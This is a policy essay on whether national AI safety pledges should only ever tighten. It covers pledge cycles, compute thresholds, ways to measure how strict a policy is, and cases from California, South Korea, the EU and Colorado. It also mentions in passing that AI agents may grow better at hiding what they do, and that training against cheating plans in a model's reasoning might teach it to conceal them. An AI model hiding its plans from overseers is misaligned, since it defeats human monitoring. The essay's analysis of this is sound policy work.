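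AI development is far more concentrated than emissions. The UN panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. In most other countries nobody trains frontier models, so a pledge about training them would have no effect. Those countries can still regulate how companies sell and use AI within their borders. Because development is so concentrated, an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, but if either refused, other countries could do little about it. According to a Tech Policy Press essay comparing AI summits with climate conferences, the American failure to ratify the Kyoto Protocol essentially scuttled its aim of capping emissions.

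Secrecy is a harder problem because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they may not know that a powerful AI model exists. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable models are often unreleased. The American process for designating frontier models is also classified. A government could therefore publish an impressive rule and quietly exempt the systems that matter most.

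One response is to begin with pledges about disclosure. The governments and companies behind the November declaration agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Each later pledge could commit a country to publishing more, and outsiders could check whether it did without needing access to the models.

Rivalry also gives governments stronger reasons to hold back on AI safety than on climate. A country that closes coal plants gets cleaner air whatever others do, but one that delays a powerful AI model might give a rival a commercial or military lead. The United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

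But some safety measures do benefit the country that adopts them, because no government gains from losing control of its own systems. Negotiators could start with those measures and leave out military AI. That would create an obvious loophole, since a government could move sensitive work into a military programme.

Finally, cheaper technology helps countries do more on climate in each round, whereas the UN panel expects AI agents to become harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. A government might therefore try harder each time and still achieve less safety. So the duty should apply to what governments require of developers and how well they enforce it, but should not make them guarantee a level of risk.

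### When countries should renew their pledges

Five years is too long an interval for AI. The table applies the panel's estimated doubling times to several possible cycles.

| Time between pledges | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

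The last row is not a forecast, since the trend may slow or speed up. But even at the slower rate, capacity would grow almost fivefold during the EU's 16-month postponement.

Very short intervals would also be a problem, because legislatures work slowly. The Council of Europe's treaty took 20 months to get its first ratification. A government that had to submit a new pledge every six months would probably change its wording more often than its laws. Two years seems a reasonable maximum. A president who revoked a predecessor's policy on the first day in office would then have to explain the decision well before the next election.

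An agreement could also require new pledges when AI reaches a particular level of capability. The leaders who signed the September call want governments to explore an institution that would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not describe how this would work, but the basic steps are fairly clear:

1. The parties agree in advance on a dangerous ability and a test for it. They might choose an agent's ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help.
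2. A developer or public testing institute whose model passes the test reports the result to the parties within a few days.
3. Each party then has a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to submit a stronger pledge or explain how its current policy already deals with the new ability.

Developers would usually be the first to know that a model had crossed the threshold, and they would have a reason not to test for it. Independent evaluators and protected channels for whistleblowers, both of which the November declaration supports, would make it harder for them to avoid testing.

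The definition also needs to be precise. Bello cites a September 2026 American executive order that defines "Super Intelligence" as the technologies already covered by "artificial intelligence". If every AI system counts as superintelligent, the term cannot determine when stricter checks begin. A treaty should therefore specify a test and a score, and let the parties replace the test when it stops distinguishing between models.

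Serious incidents could be a second trigger. They may be easier to establish than a capability, although some harm has already occurred by then. The breach of Hugging Face would have been enough to convene governments in summer 2026, before the next scheduled round. Either trigger should start a review before it requires governments to tighten any particular rule, because the event may show that the existing rule addressed the wrong danger.

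## When one national AI safety policy counts as stronger than the last

An agreement that requires a stronger pledge every two years, or after each dangerous new capability, needs a way to tell whether a new pledge is stronger than the last. AI policies differ in whom they cover, what they require and how strictly they are enforced, and there is no agreed way to weigh a wider reporting duty against a smaller fine, for example.

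### Comparing policies without weights

Suppose reviewers score each policy on seven dimensions: the developers it covers, the duties it imposes, the threshold at which those duties begin, independent testing, incident reporting, penalties and enforcement staff. Higher scores mean stricter policies. If the old policy scores a₁ to a₇ and the new one b₁ to b₇, the new policy is clearly stronger when:

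bᵢ ≥ aᵢ on every dimension, and bᵢ > aᵢ on at least one

Economists call this dominance. It requires no judgment about which dimensions matter most, but it rarely gives an answer when a government replaces its whole policy. If a new policy were equally likely to be stricter or laxer on each dimension, with no ties, one policy would dominate the other in only one case out of 64. Amendments are easier to judge. A law that only adds an incident-reporting duty, for example, counts as stronger.

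A government could also pass by hiring one more inspector. It would fail if it dropped a minor paperwork duty in exchange for mandatory outside testing, even though most people would call that change an improvement. To allow trades like that, reviewers need to assign weights to the parts of a policy.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

In the invented example below, the old policy covers most developers and requires a lot of them, but the regulator is weak. The new policy covers only the largest developers and requires slightly less of them, but it makes incident reporting compulsory and pays for inspectors. Scores run from 1 to 5.

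| Dimension | Old policy | New policy | Weights that favour scope | Weights that favour enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 4 | 2 | 30% | 10% |
| Duties | 4 | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Independent testing | 3 | 3 | 20% | 20% |
| Incident reporting | 2 | 4 | 10% | 30% |
| Penalties and staff | 2 | 4 | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted score, old policy | | | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Weighted score, new policy | | | 2.9 | 3.5 |

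Both sets of weights are defensible. Someone who fears a dangerous model from a small, unregulated company will care most about coverage, while someone who thinks an unenforced duty is worth little will care most about enforcement. The new policy scores higher than the old one only if the weights on reporting and enforcement add up to more than the weight on coverage plus half the weight on duties. A government that set the weights after seeing the scores could therefore choose which policy counts as stronger.

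Real indices have the same problem. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries and then recalculates the ranking with other weights and scales. China ranks 42nd, but its position ranges from 40th to 72nd across 13 versions of the calculation. South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th. Norway comes first every time. Even among the simpler methods, only about a third of countries move five places or fewer.

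*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), an index of government powers over misinformation, gives 5 points for imprisonment, 3 for fines, 2 for content removal and 1 for corrections. Its regional findings stayed much the same under equal weights but, according to the index, other weights may still change the scores of individual jurisdictions, which a progression duty would depend on.

### When the text stays the same but its strength changes

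Several AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which developers they regulate. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, general-purpose models classed as having "systemic risk" carry extra duties, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this class. American texts, including Executive Order 14110 and California's current law, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. South Korea uses 10²⁶ as part of its definition of high-performance AI.

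The compute thresholds stay fixed while training runs grow. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, put the growth in compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. The group's estimates for individual models fit this trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 22 times as many.

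A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many publicly released models will exceed each threshold.

| | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% range | 103–306 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. It concluded that regulators would have to either handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

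But better methods can reduce the compute that a given capability requires. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If compute needs fall at the same rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes about 10²⁵ two years later, and a developer can offer it while staying below the American compute threshold. A newer flagship model can even need less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that developers were putting their limited compute into post-training, the stage after a model's main training, because it was bringing large gains. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again.

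These two trends mean that no fixed number keeps a policy equally strict. Let T be the original threshold and t the number of years since a government set it:

- To keep covering the same capability, the threshold has to fall to T ÷ 3ᵗ.
- To keep the same distance from the largest training runs, it has to rise to T × 5ᵗ.

Starting from 10²⁶, the first rule gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and the second gives 2.5 × 10²⁷. The first suits a government worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, while the second suits one that wants to watch only the leading developers, whose models may do things no earlier model could.

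The EU has already debated whether to raise the threshold above which an AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and LexisNexis (2026), in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold.

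If the EU raised its compute threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028, the threshold would be ten times looser, but by the median forecast the rule would cover 81 models, up from about 30 under the stricter threshold in April 2025. A progression duty therefore has to specify which measure counts. The fairest method is to apply the old and new rules to the models that exist on the day of the change, much as analysts restated Brazil's old target on its new baseline. By that method, the EU would have loosened its policy, because about 84 models would no longer be covered. The EU could then cite the growth in coverage since 2025 as part of its defence.

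The number of models above a compute threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI found 33 public models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations by about mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. When it estimates compute from a model's test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators need developers' own records to count more accurately.

A law may also cover models that fall below its threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, although its training took only 10²⁴ operations. Article 51 allows this for models with an equivalent impact. So the strength of the EU's rule depends partly on how often officials use that power, which readers can't tell from the text of the law.

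### California's two bills

California's two frontier AI bills are a useful first test, though they are state rather than national policy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

| Dimension | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Depends on the developer |
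| Duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; be able to shut the model down | Publish a safety framework and follow it | SB 1047 |
| Independent testing | Yearly outside audit | No outside audit required | SB 1047 |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the incident |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | SB 1047, for expensive models |

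SB 1047 does not dominate SB 53, because the newer law is stricter in some situations. A company that spent $80 million training a model above the compute threshold would not have been covered by SB 1047 but has some duties under SB 53. Still, Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the vetoed SB 1047 the stricter of the two, and that seems right. Dominance can therefore fail to rank two policies that informed readers would be able to rank.

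The choice of comparison matters more than the scores here. SB 1047 never became law, and compared with the rules in force in September 2025, SB 53 added duties for frontier developers and removed none, so it easily counts as stronger. A progression duty should require comparison with the policies in force, because otherwise an ambitious bill that failed would count against the compromise that followed it.

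### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea relied mainly on data protection law and voluntary ethics standards until its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act added transparency duties, extra rules for high-impact and high-performance systems, and fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies can be fined for refusing an inspection or defying an order to correct a problem.

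The South Korean government then put off enforcement. The US International Trade Administration says South Korean officials will defer investigations and fines for at least a year, except in exceptional cases. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* cites ministry documents describing the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". In October 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) still described the first year as focused more on guidance than punishment.

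South Korea's Act is stronger than what came before, even with the grace period, because it added duties and removed none. But in 2026 it is much weaker in practice than on paper, and this gap will narrow when the grace period ends, without any change to the Act. Under a progression duty, South Korea could then claim credit twice, first for passing the law and later for starting to enforce it. Reviewers could prevent this by scoring only what is in effect on the date of each pledge.

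South Korean legislators are already trying to change the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security, and another would make companies define in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from the duty to label AI-generated content. If parliament passed all three, the new Act would be stricter on safety but laxer on labelling, so neither version would dominate the other.

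### Federal policy in the United States

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 was plainly a step back, because it ended compulsory reporting on the largest models. Comparing that order with federal policy in late 2026 is harder. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the July 2025 AI Action Plan contains more than 90 actions. An index that only counted measures could therefore record an advance. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 may also give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, whereas the 2023 order only required developers to report the results of their own tests.

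Whether current policy is stronger than the previous version depends on how much credit voluntary measures deserve. If they deserve none, current policy is weaker on both reporting and testing. If they deserve some, it is weaker on duties and perhaps stronger on testing, and neither version is stronger in every respect. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore score legal force separately from detail. On their five-point scale for legal force, the EU and South Korean acts each get 5 and Singapore's voluntary framework gets 2, although they note that voluntary guidance can describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute.

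The names of institutions are a poor guide too. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its remit no longer covers bias or freedom of speech, but it added a team on criminal misuse. The American institute lost "safety" from its name but kept a testing role. Budgets, staff numbers and access to unreleased models would be better guides.

### How AI developers have revised their own commitments

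Companies have been revising their own AI commitments for longer than governments have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause development or deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally but added a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of some of those reports.

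PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's stated reason, which is that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. A contributor to the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional promise conditional. The climate equivalent is replacing an unconditional target with one that depends on what others do.

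Neither version dominates the other, because the new one promises less restraint but more disclosure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, supports the added transparency but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company would not keep. This is a serious problem for any rule against backsliding. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have kept its pause commitment on paper without intending to honour it, or never made the commitment in 2023.

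OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

These policies also change quickly. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. A government pledge that relied on such policies could change in substance several times between reviews held every two years.

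### Possible yardsticks

Prabhakar and colleagues offer the most developed method for scoring the text of a national policy. They assess all of a country's official AI instruments together against 25 criteria in five equally weighted categories. Reviewers score each criterion from 1 (the provision is absent) to 5 (it is fully specified) and must cite the passage that supports each score. They also fix a cutoff date and start a new version after every major change, which is what a progression duty would require. Anyone who wants different weights must declare them before scoring and also publish the result under the default weights.

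The method's main weakness is that it covers only documents. A carefully drafted law that nobody enforces can score well, as South Korea's might in 2026. The authors also warn that two policies with different strengths can get the same total, and that the steps on the scale are not necessarily equal. Moving from 1 to 2 may matter far more or far less than moving from 4 to 5.

Economists have tried for decades to measure how strict environmental rules are. In *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, Brunel and Levinson (2016) identify four conceptual obstacles that better data alone would not remove, and each probably has a counterpart in AI.

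| Obstacle | In environmental policy | In AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Multidimensionality | Rules cover many pollutants in different ways | Rules cover testing, reporting, security and more |
| Simultaneity | Heavy pollution can lead to strict rules, so the two appear together | Serious incidents can lead to strict rules |
| Industrial composition | The same rule costs more where dirty industries are common | The same rule matters more where companies train frontier models |
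| Capital vintage | Rules are often tougher on new plants than on old ones | Rules may give models already on the market more time or an exemption |

Comparing a country only with its own past reduces the third obstacle, but not by much, because a national AI industry can change within two years.

The environmental indices are still useful. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes its index as a simplification of a multidimensional reality, but reports that it correlates fairly well with business surveys and with measures based on environmental outcomes. An AI index might likewise show whether policy across many countries has tightened over a decade, which is easier to judge than whether one government's 2028 policy goes further than its 2026 policy.

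Resources are easier to count. A government can publish how many people it employs to test models and enforce rules, and how much computing power they have. But the workload also changes. A regulator with 60 specialists for 30 models would need 330 specialists to keep the same ratio if there were 165 models. Even a well-funded institute may lack the legal power to demand access to a model.

Measured outcomes would be the best way to compare policies if they were reliable, because the aim is to prevent harm. But reported incidents can rise even as actual incidents fall. Suppose a new law cuts serious incidents from 100 a year to 75 and doubles the share that get reported from 20% to 40%. Reported incidents would rise from 20 to 30, and the law would appear to have failed. The worst outcomes are also so rare that a country could go years without one even under a very weak policy.

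An expert panel could weigh all this evidence and explain its reasoning. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend that reviewers score a policy separately before discussing it, and publish how closely their scores agreed. If two competent reviewers often disagree by a full point, a rise of 0.2 in the total is meaningless. The greater difficulty is political, because governments would probably resist such judgments even more on AI than they have on climate.

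### A duty to explain any loosening

Another option is to let governments loosen a rule but require them to explain why. Reviewers then only need to find any dimension on which the new policy is weaker, without assigning weights to decide whether gains elsewhere make up for it.

SB 53 already puts such a duty on companies. A large frontier developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so a developer could describe an important change as a clarification and give no reasons.

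In one area, the EU requires more than an explanation. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act allows limits on some requirements for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Those laws must protect people at least as well on the requirement concerned, and the limit must "not reduce the overall level of protection". Protection must therefore be compared both on single requirements and overall. The clause gives no method for measuring the overall level, so the Commission will have to work one out in the detailed rules due by August 2027.

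For national AI policies, the trigger could be any lower score on an agreed list of dimensions, with both policies applied to the models and developers that exist at the time. Delayed enforcement would count, and so would a higher compute threshold. The government would then publish:

- which duties had become weaker, and which models or developers they no longer covered;
- the evidence that led to the change;
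- any new measure meant to offset it;
- the date on which it would review the result.

It should do this before the change takes effect, so that other governments and outside experts have time to respond. Secret evidence could go to a small group of reviewers with security clearance.

Under this duty, South Korea would have had to justify its grace period, and the United States the end of compulsory reporting. The EU would have to name the models that a higher threshold would no longer cover. The duty's main weakness is that all three could still have gone ahead, since a government that does not mind criticism can simply give a poor reason. A presumption against backward steps, as in human rights law, would help only if someone judged the government's answer. Without a judge, the duty works only through publicity, so the figures, which Brazil left out in 2020, matter more than the government's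 reasons.

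## The risk that a one-way rule keeps mistaken early AI rules in place

Unlike a duty to explain, a progression duty does not leave a government free to loosen a bad rule. It can therefore cause lock-in, where a rule is so hard to undo that it stays in place after evidence has shown it to be mistaken.

One argument against a ratchet for AI is that lawmakers know little when they write the first rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind modern chatbots. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A ratchet would have allowed that correction because it made the law stricter, but it would forbid removing a requirement that turned out to be useless or harmful.

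Some strict rules could make AI less safe. Suppose a law requires developers to penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning contains a plan to cheat. If researchers later find that this teaches models to hide their plans, the government should repeal the requirement, but reviewers would record the repeal as a step backwards. Climate policy rarely has this problem, because an emissions target that is too strict wastes money but seldom adds to emissions.

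### A model with two periods

A small model shows how much loss the ratchet causes. Suppose the right level of strictness is either 0 or 10, with equal odds. A government sets a rule of strictness x for the first period, then learns the right level and sets a second rule. Its loss in each period is the square of the gap between its rule and the right level, so a rule of 4 produces a loss of 16 if the right level is 0 and 36 if it is 10.

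If the government can revise freely, its second rule will be exactly right, and only the first period matters:

expected loss = ½x² + ½(10 − x)²

The best first rule is 5, and the expected loss is 25.

Now suppose strictness can never fall. If the right level is 10, the government can still raise its rule to 10. If the right level is 0, it has to keep x and pays x² twice:

expected loss = ½(2x²) + ½(10 − x)² = x² + ½(10 − x)²

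With the ratchet, the best first rule is 3.33, a third weaker than without it, and the expected loss is 33.3, a third higher. About 5.6 of the extra 8.3 comes from being stuck with a rule that is too strict, and the rest comes from starting lower. A government that ignored the ratchet and started at 5 anyway would have an even higher expected loss of 37.5.

The government in the model starts low even though it has no rivals and wants only to get the rule right. Its caution therefore has a different cause from the strategic low pledges that economists study.

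### When a ratchet helps

In the model, a ratchet can increase the expected loss even when weak regulation is much more dangerous than excessive regulation. Suppose a rule that is too lax does four times as much harm as one that is too strict by the same amount. Adding a ratchet then lowers the best first rule from 8 to 6.67 and raises the expected loss from 40 to 66.7. The ratchet does more damage here than when the two errors are equally harmful, because a government that can revise freely would tighten its rule anyway once it learned of the danger. The weaker first rule is a concern for anyone who fears a catastrophe in the first few years.

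A ratchet helps only if something would otherwise loosen a good rule. Suppose lobbyists have a probability q of controlling the second rule, and always choose the lowest level allowed. Without a ratchet that level is 0, and with one it is the first rule. When the two kinds of error cost the same, the expected losses are:

- without a ratchet: 25 + 50q
- with a ratchet: 100(1 + q) ÷ (3 + q)

| Chance that lobbyists win | Equal costs, no ratchet | Equal costs, ratchet | Laxity costs four times as much, no ratchet | Laxity costs four times as much, ratchet |
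|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 33.3 | 40 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 30 | 35.5 | 60 | 68.8 |
| 25% | 37.5 | 38.5 | 90 | 71.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 42.9 | 140 | 75 |

If overly strict and overly lax rules do equal harm, the ratchet is worth having when lobbyists have more than about a 28% chance of winning. If lax rules do four times as much harm as strict ones, that threshold drops to about 15%. So the danger of weak regulation strengthens the case for a ratchet, but only in combination with political pressure.

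Nobody knows what q is for AI. Governments have loosened several AI rules since 2025, but some of those changes may have been justified. The model also assumes that people find out in time whether a rule was mistaken and that everyone accepts the answer, which seldom happens in real disputes over early rules.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause in American food law shows how a reasonable early rule can become outdated. Congress adopted it in 1958. It bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, records that Congress added similar clauses for colourings in 1960 and animal drugs in 1968.

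Supporters had a good argument at the time. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, told Congress that no one knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He promised to ask for more discretion once scientists could set one.

In 1958, chemists could detect a substance in food only if it made up at least 50 parts per million, according to Merrill, a legal scholar. They later learned to detect parts per trillion, amounts tens of millions of times smaller. Toxicologists also identified many more carcinogens. The same words therefore covered far more products than Congress had expected.

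In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled on two cosmetic dyes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them after government scientists estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for one and one in nine million for the other. The judges agreed that these risks were trivial but held, "with some reluctance", that the Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing color additives allowed no exception, so only Congress could change it. They also saw that the ban could make people less safe. A manufacturer that could not use a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might legally switch to a poisonous one with a one-in-10-million risk of some other harm.

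The clause caused similar trouble with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved many of them before anyone knew they caused cancer in animals, and withdrawing an approval was difficult. Manufacturers then developed replacements that seemed safer but were also possible carcinogens. Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox* explains that the EPA felt unable to approve these, so the more dangerous products stayed on the market.

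In 1988 the EPA tried to solve the problem by accepting negligible risks. California, a trade union federation and several campaign groups objected (Federal Register, 1996). The Ninth Circuit ruled against the agency over four pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). In 1996 Congress voted unanimously to take pesticide residues out of the clause and apply one standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", to raw and processed food. It also required an extra margin of safety for infants.

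Some of the clause's reputation is undeserved. Turner points out that it never banned every trace of a cancer-causing pesticide, because processed food could contain as much as the law allowed in the raw crop. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, by the environmental group EWG, estimates that the clause affected perhaps 80 of 8,000 food uses of pesticides. Turner also defends rigid rules because they limit officials' discretion, and he doubts that regulators can reliably measure a one-in-a-million risk. In the model, a rigid rule makes more sense to someone who expects officials to use their discretion badly.

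The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 for food and ingested drugs (FDA, 2025). It acted "as a matter of law" after studies found that the dye caused cancer in male rats. The agency also stated that the way the dye causes these cancers does not occur in humans.

No one-way rule protected the Delaney Clause, and Congress could have amended it at any time. Even so, eight years passed between the EPA's attempt to soften the clause and the 1996 law. With AI pledges due every two years, a delay that long would span four rounds, and a progression duty would require a stricter policy in each. The 1996 law would also be hard to classify as stricter or weaker, because it lifted a ban on some residues but tightened the standard for others.

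### The EU's changes to the AI Act

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU adopted them the following summer as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
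| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The case for calling this a correction is that companies could not yet comply efficiently. According to the regulation's preamble, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems, so keeping the old dates would have raised costs significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Some parts are stricter than before, including the two new bans and the EU AI Office's stronger powers to inspect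 and fine companies.

European digital rights groups, by contrast, attacked the wider package as a rollback when the Commission proposed it. Parts of the final text support this criticism. From February 2025, the Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but companies now only have to "take measures to support" such knowledge. Providers who decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk can also register it with less information.

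The 16-month postponement also gives companies more time to launch systems that may never have to meet the high-risk rules. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling units of the same model. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act regulates too much and that the EU's cosmetic changes have only given it more time. If she is right, the EU has postponed excessive rules without correcting them.

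The missing standards justify some delay, but they do not explain the weaker training duty. Public bodies were also partly to blame for the standards being late. If late preparation always counts as a reason for postponing a rule, a government that dislikes the rule can delay it by preparing slowly.

A progression test could easily miss the postponement. The high-risk duties had never applied, so a comparison of the rules in force before and after July 2026 would show no weakening. To catch it, reviewers would have to compare what the old and new versions require on the same future date.

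### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado has revised its AI law even more often, and before any of its main duties applied. The 2024 act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, and was due to take effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it. Legislators failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to postpone the act to June 2026. The act also faced a legal challenge from the federal government and criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

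On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) that legislators removed the duty of AI developers and users to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The new law, described in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), requires businesses to tell people when they use automated decision-making technology and to explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. That person can correct false data and ask for a human to review the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible.

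Colorado legislators repealed significant parts of the state's AI act and delayed it again, as EPIC, a privacy group, stresses in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) correctly attributes the change to mounting concern about overregulation.

The government in the model loosens its rule after learning that it was too strict. Colorado's legislators removed the duty of care before it took effect, so they had only predictions about what it would cost and whom it would protect. They may have been right to remove it, but nobody can now check that against evidence from practice.

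A ratchet would not necessarily have kept the duty in place. Polis asked for changes when he signed the 2024 act, and he might have vetoed it if changes had been impossible. Some of the act's supporters had always expected to amend it, and the 2026 law that grew out of it passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. This is consistent with the model, in which a government that cannot weaken a rule later starts with a weaker one.

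### Making a ratchet correctable

Negotiators could try to design a ratchet that lets rules be loosened in response to evidence but not to lobbying. In the model, with equal costs and a 50% chance that lobbyists win, an exception that was always applied correctly would cut the expected loss to 30, compared with 42.9 under a strict ratchet and 50 without one. It would also raise the best first rule to 6, because the government would no longer fear being stuck with it. But if lobbyists controlled the exception as well, the loss would return to 50, so the value of any remedy depends heavily on who applies it.

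One remedy is to apply the ratchet to the level of protection instead of to each legal requirement. A government could then repeal the duty to penalise a model's written reasoning if it kept people just as safe by other means. Congress did something similar in 1996 when it replaced a ban on certain residues with a general safety standard.

The obvious abuse is for a government simply to declare that protection has not fallen. The EU regulation that postpones the high-risk duties promises in its preamble not to reduce the level of protection. Estimates of risk are also easy to influence, because analysts have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions. In the dye case, one of the two risk assessments came from the cosmetics industry's association. An independent body should therefore make the estimate and publish its assumptions before the government changes the rule.

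This remedy also fails if the chosen level of protection was a mistake. The Delaney Clause was meant to prevent any added cancer risk from additives, and a one-way rule applied to that goal would have been as rigid as the clause itself.

A second option is to let governments substitute equivalent measures, as the AI Act now does for some products that have their own safety laws. The Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's detailed rules on this. Outsiders can check equivalence more easily than protection in general because it is a narrower test.

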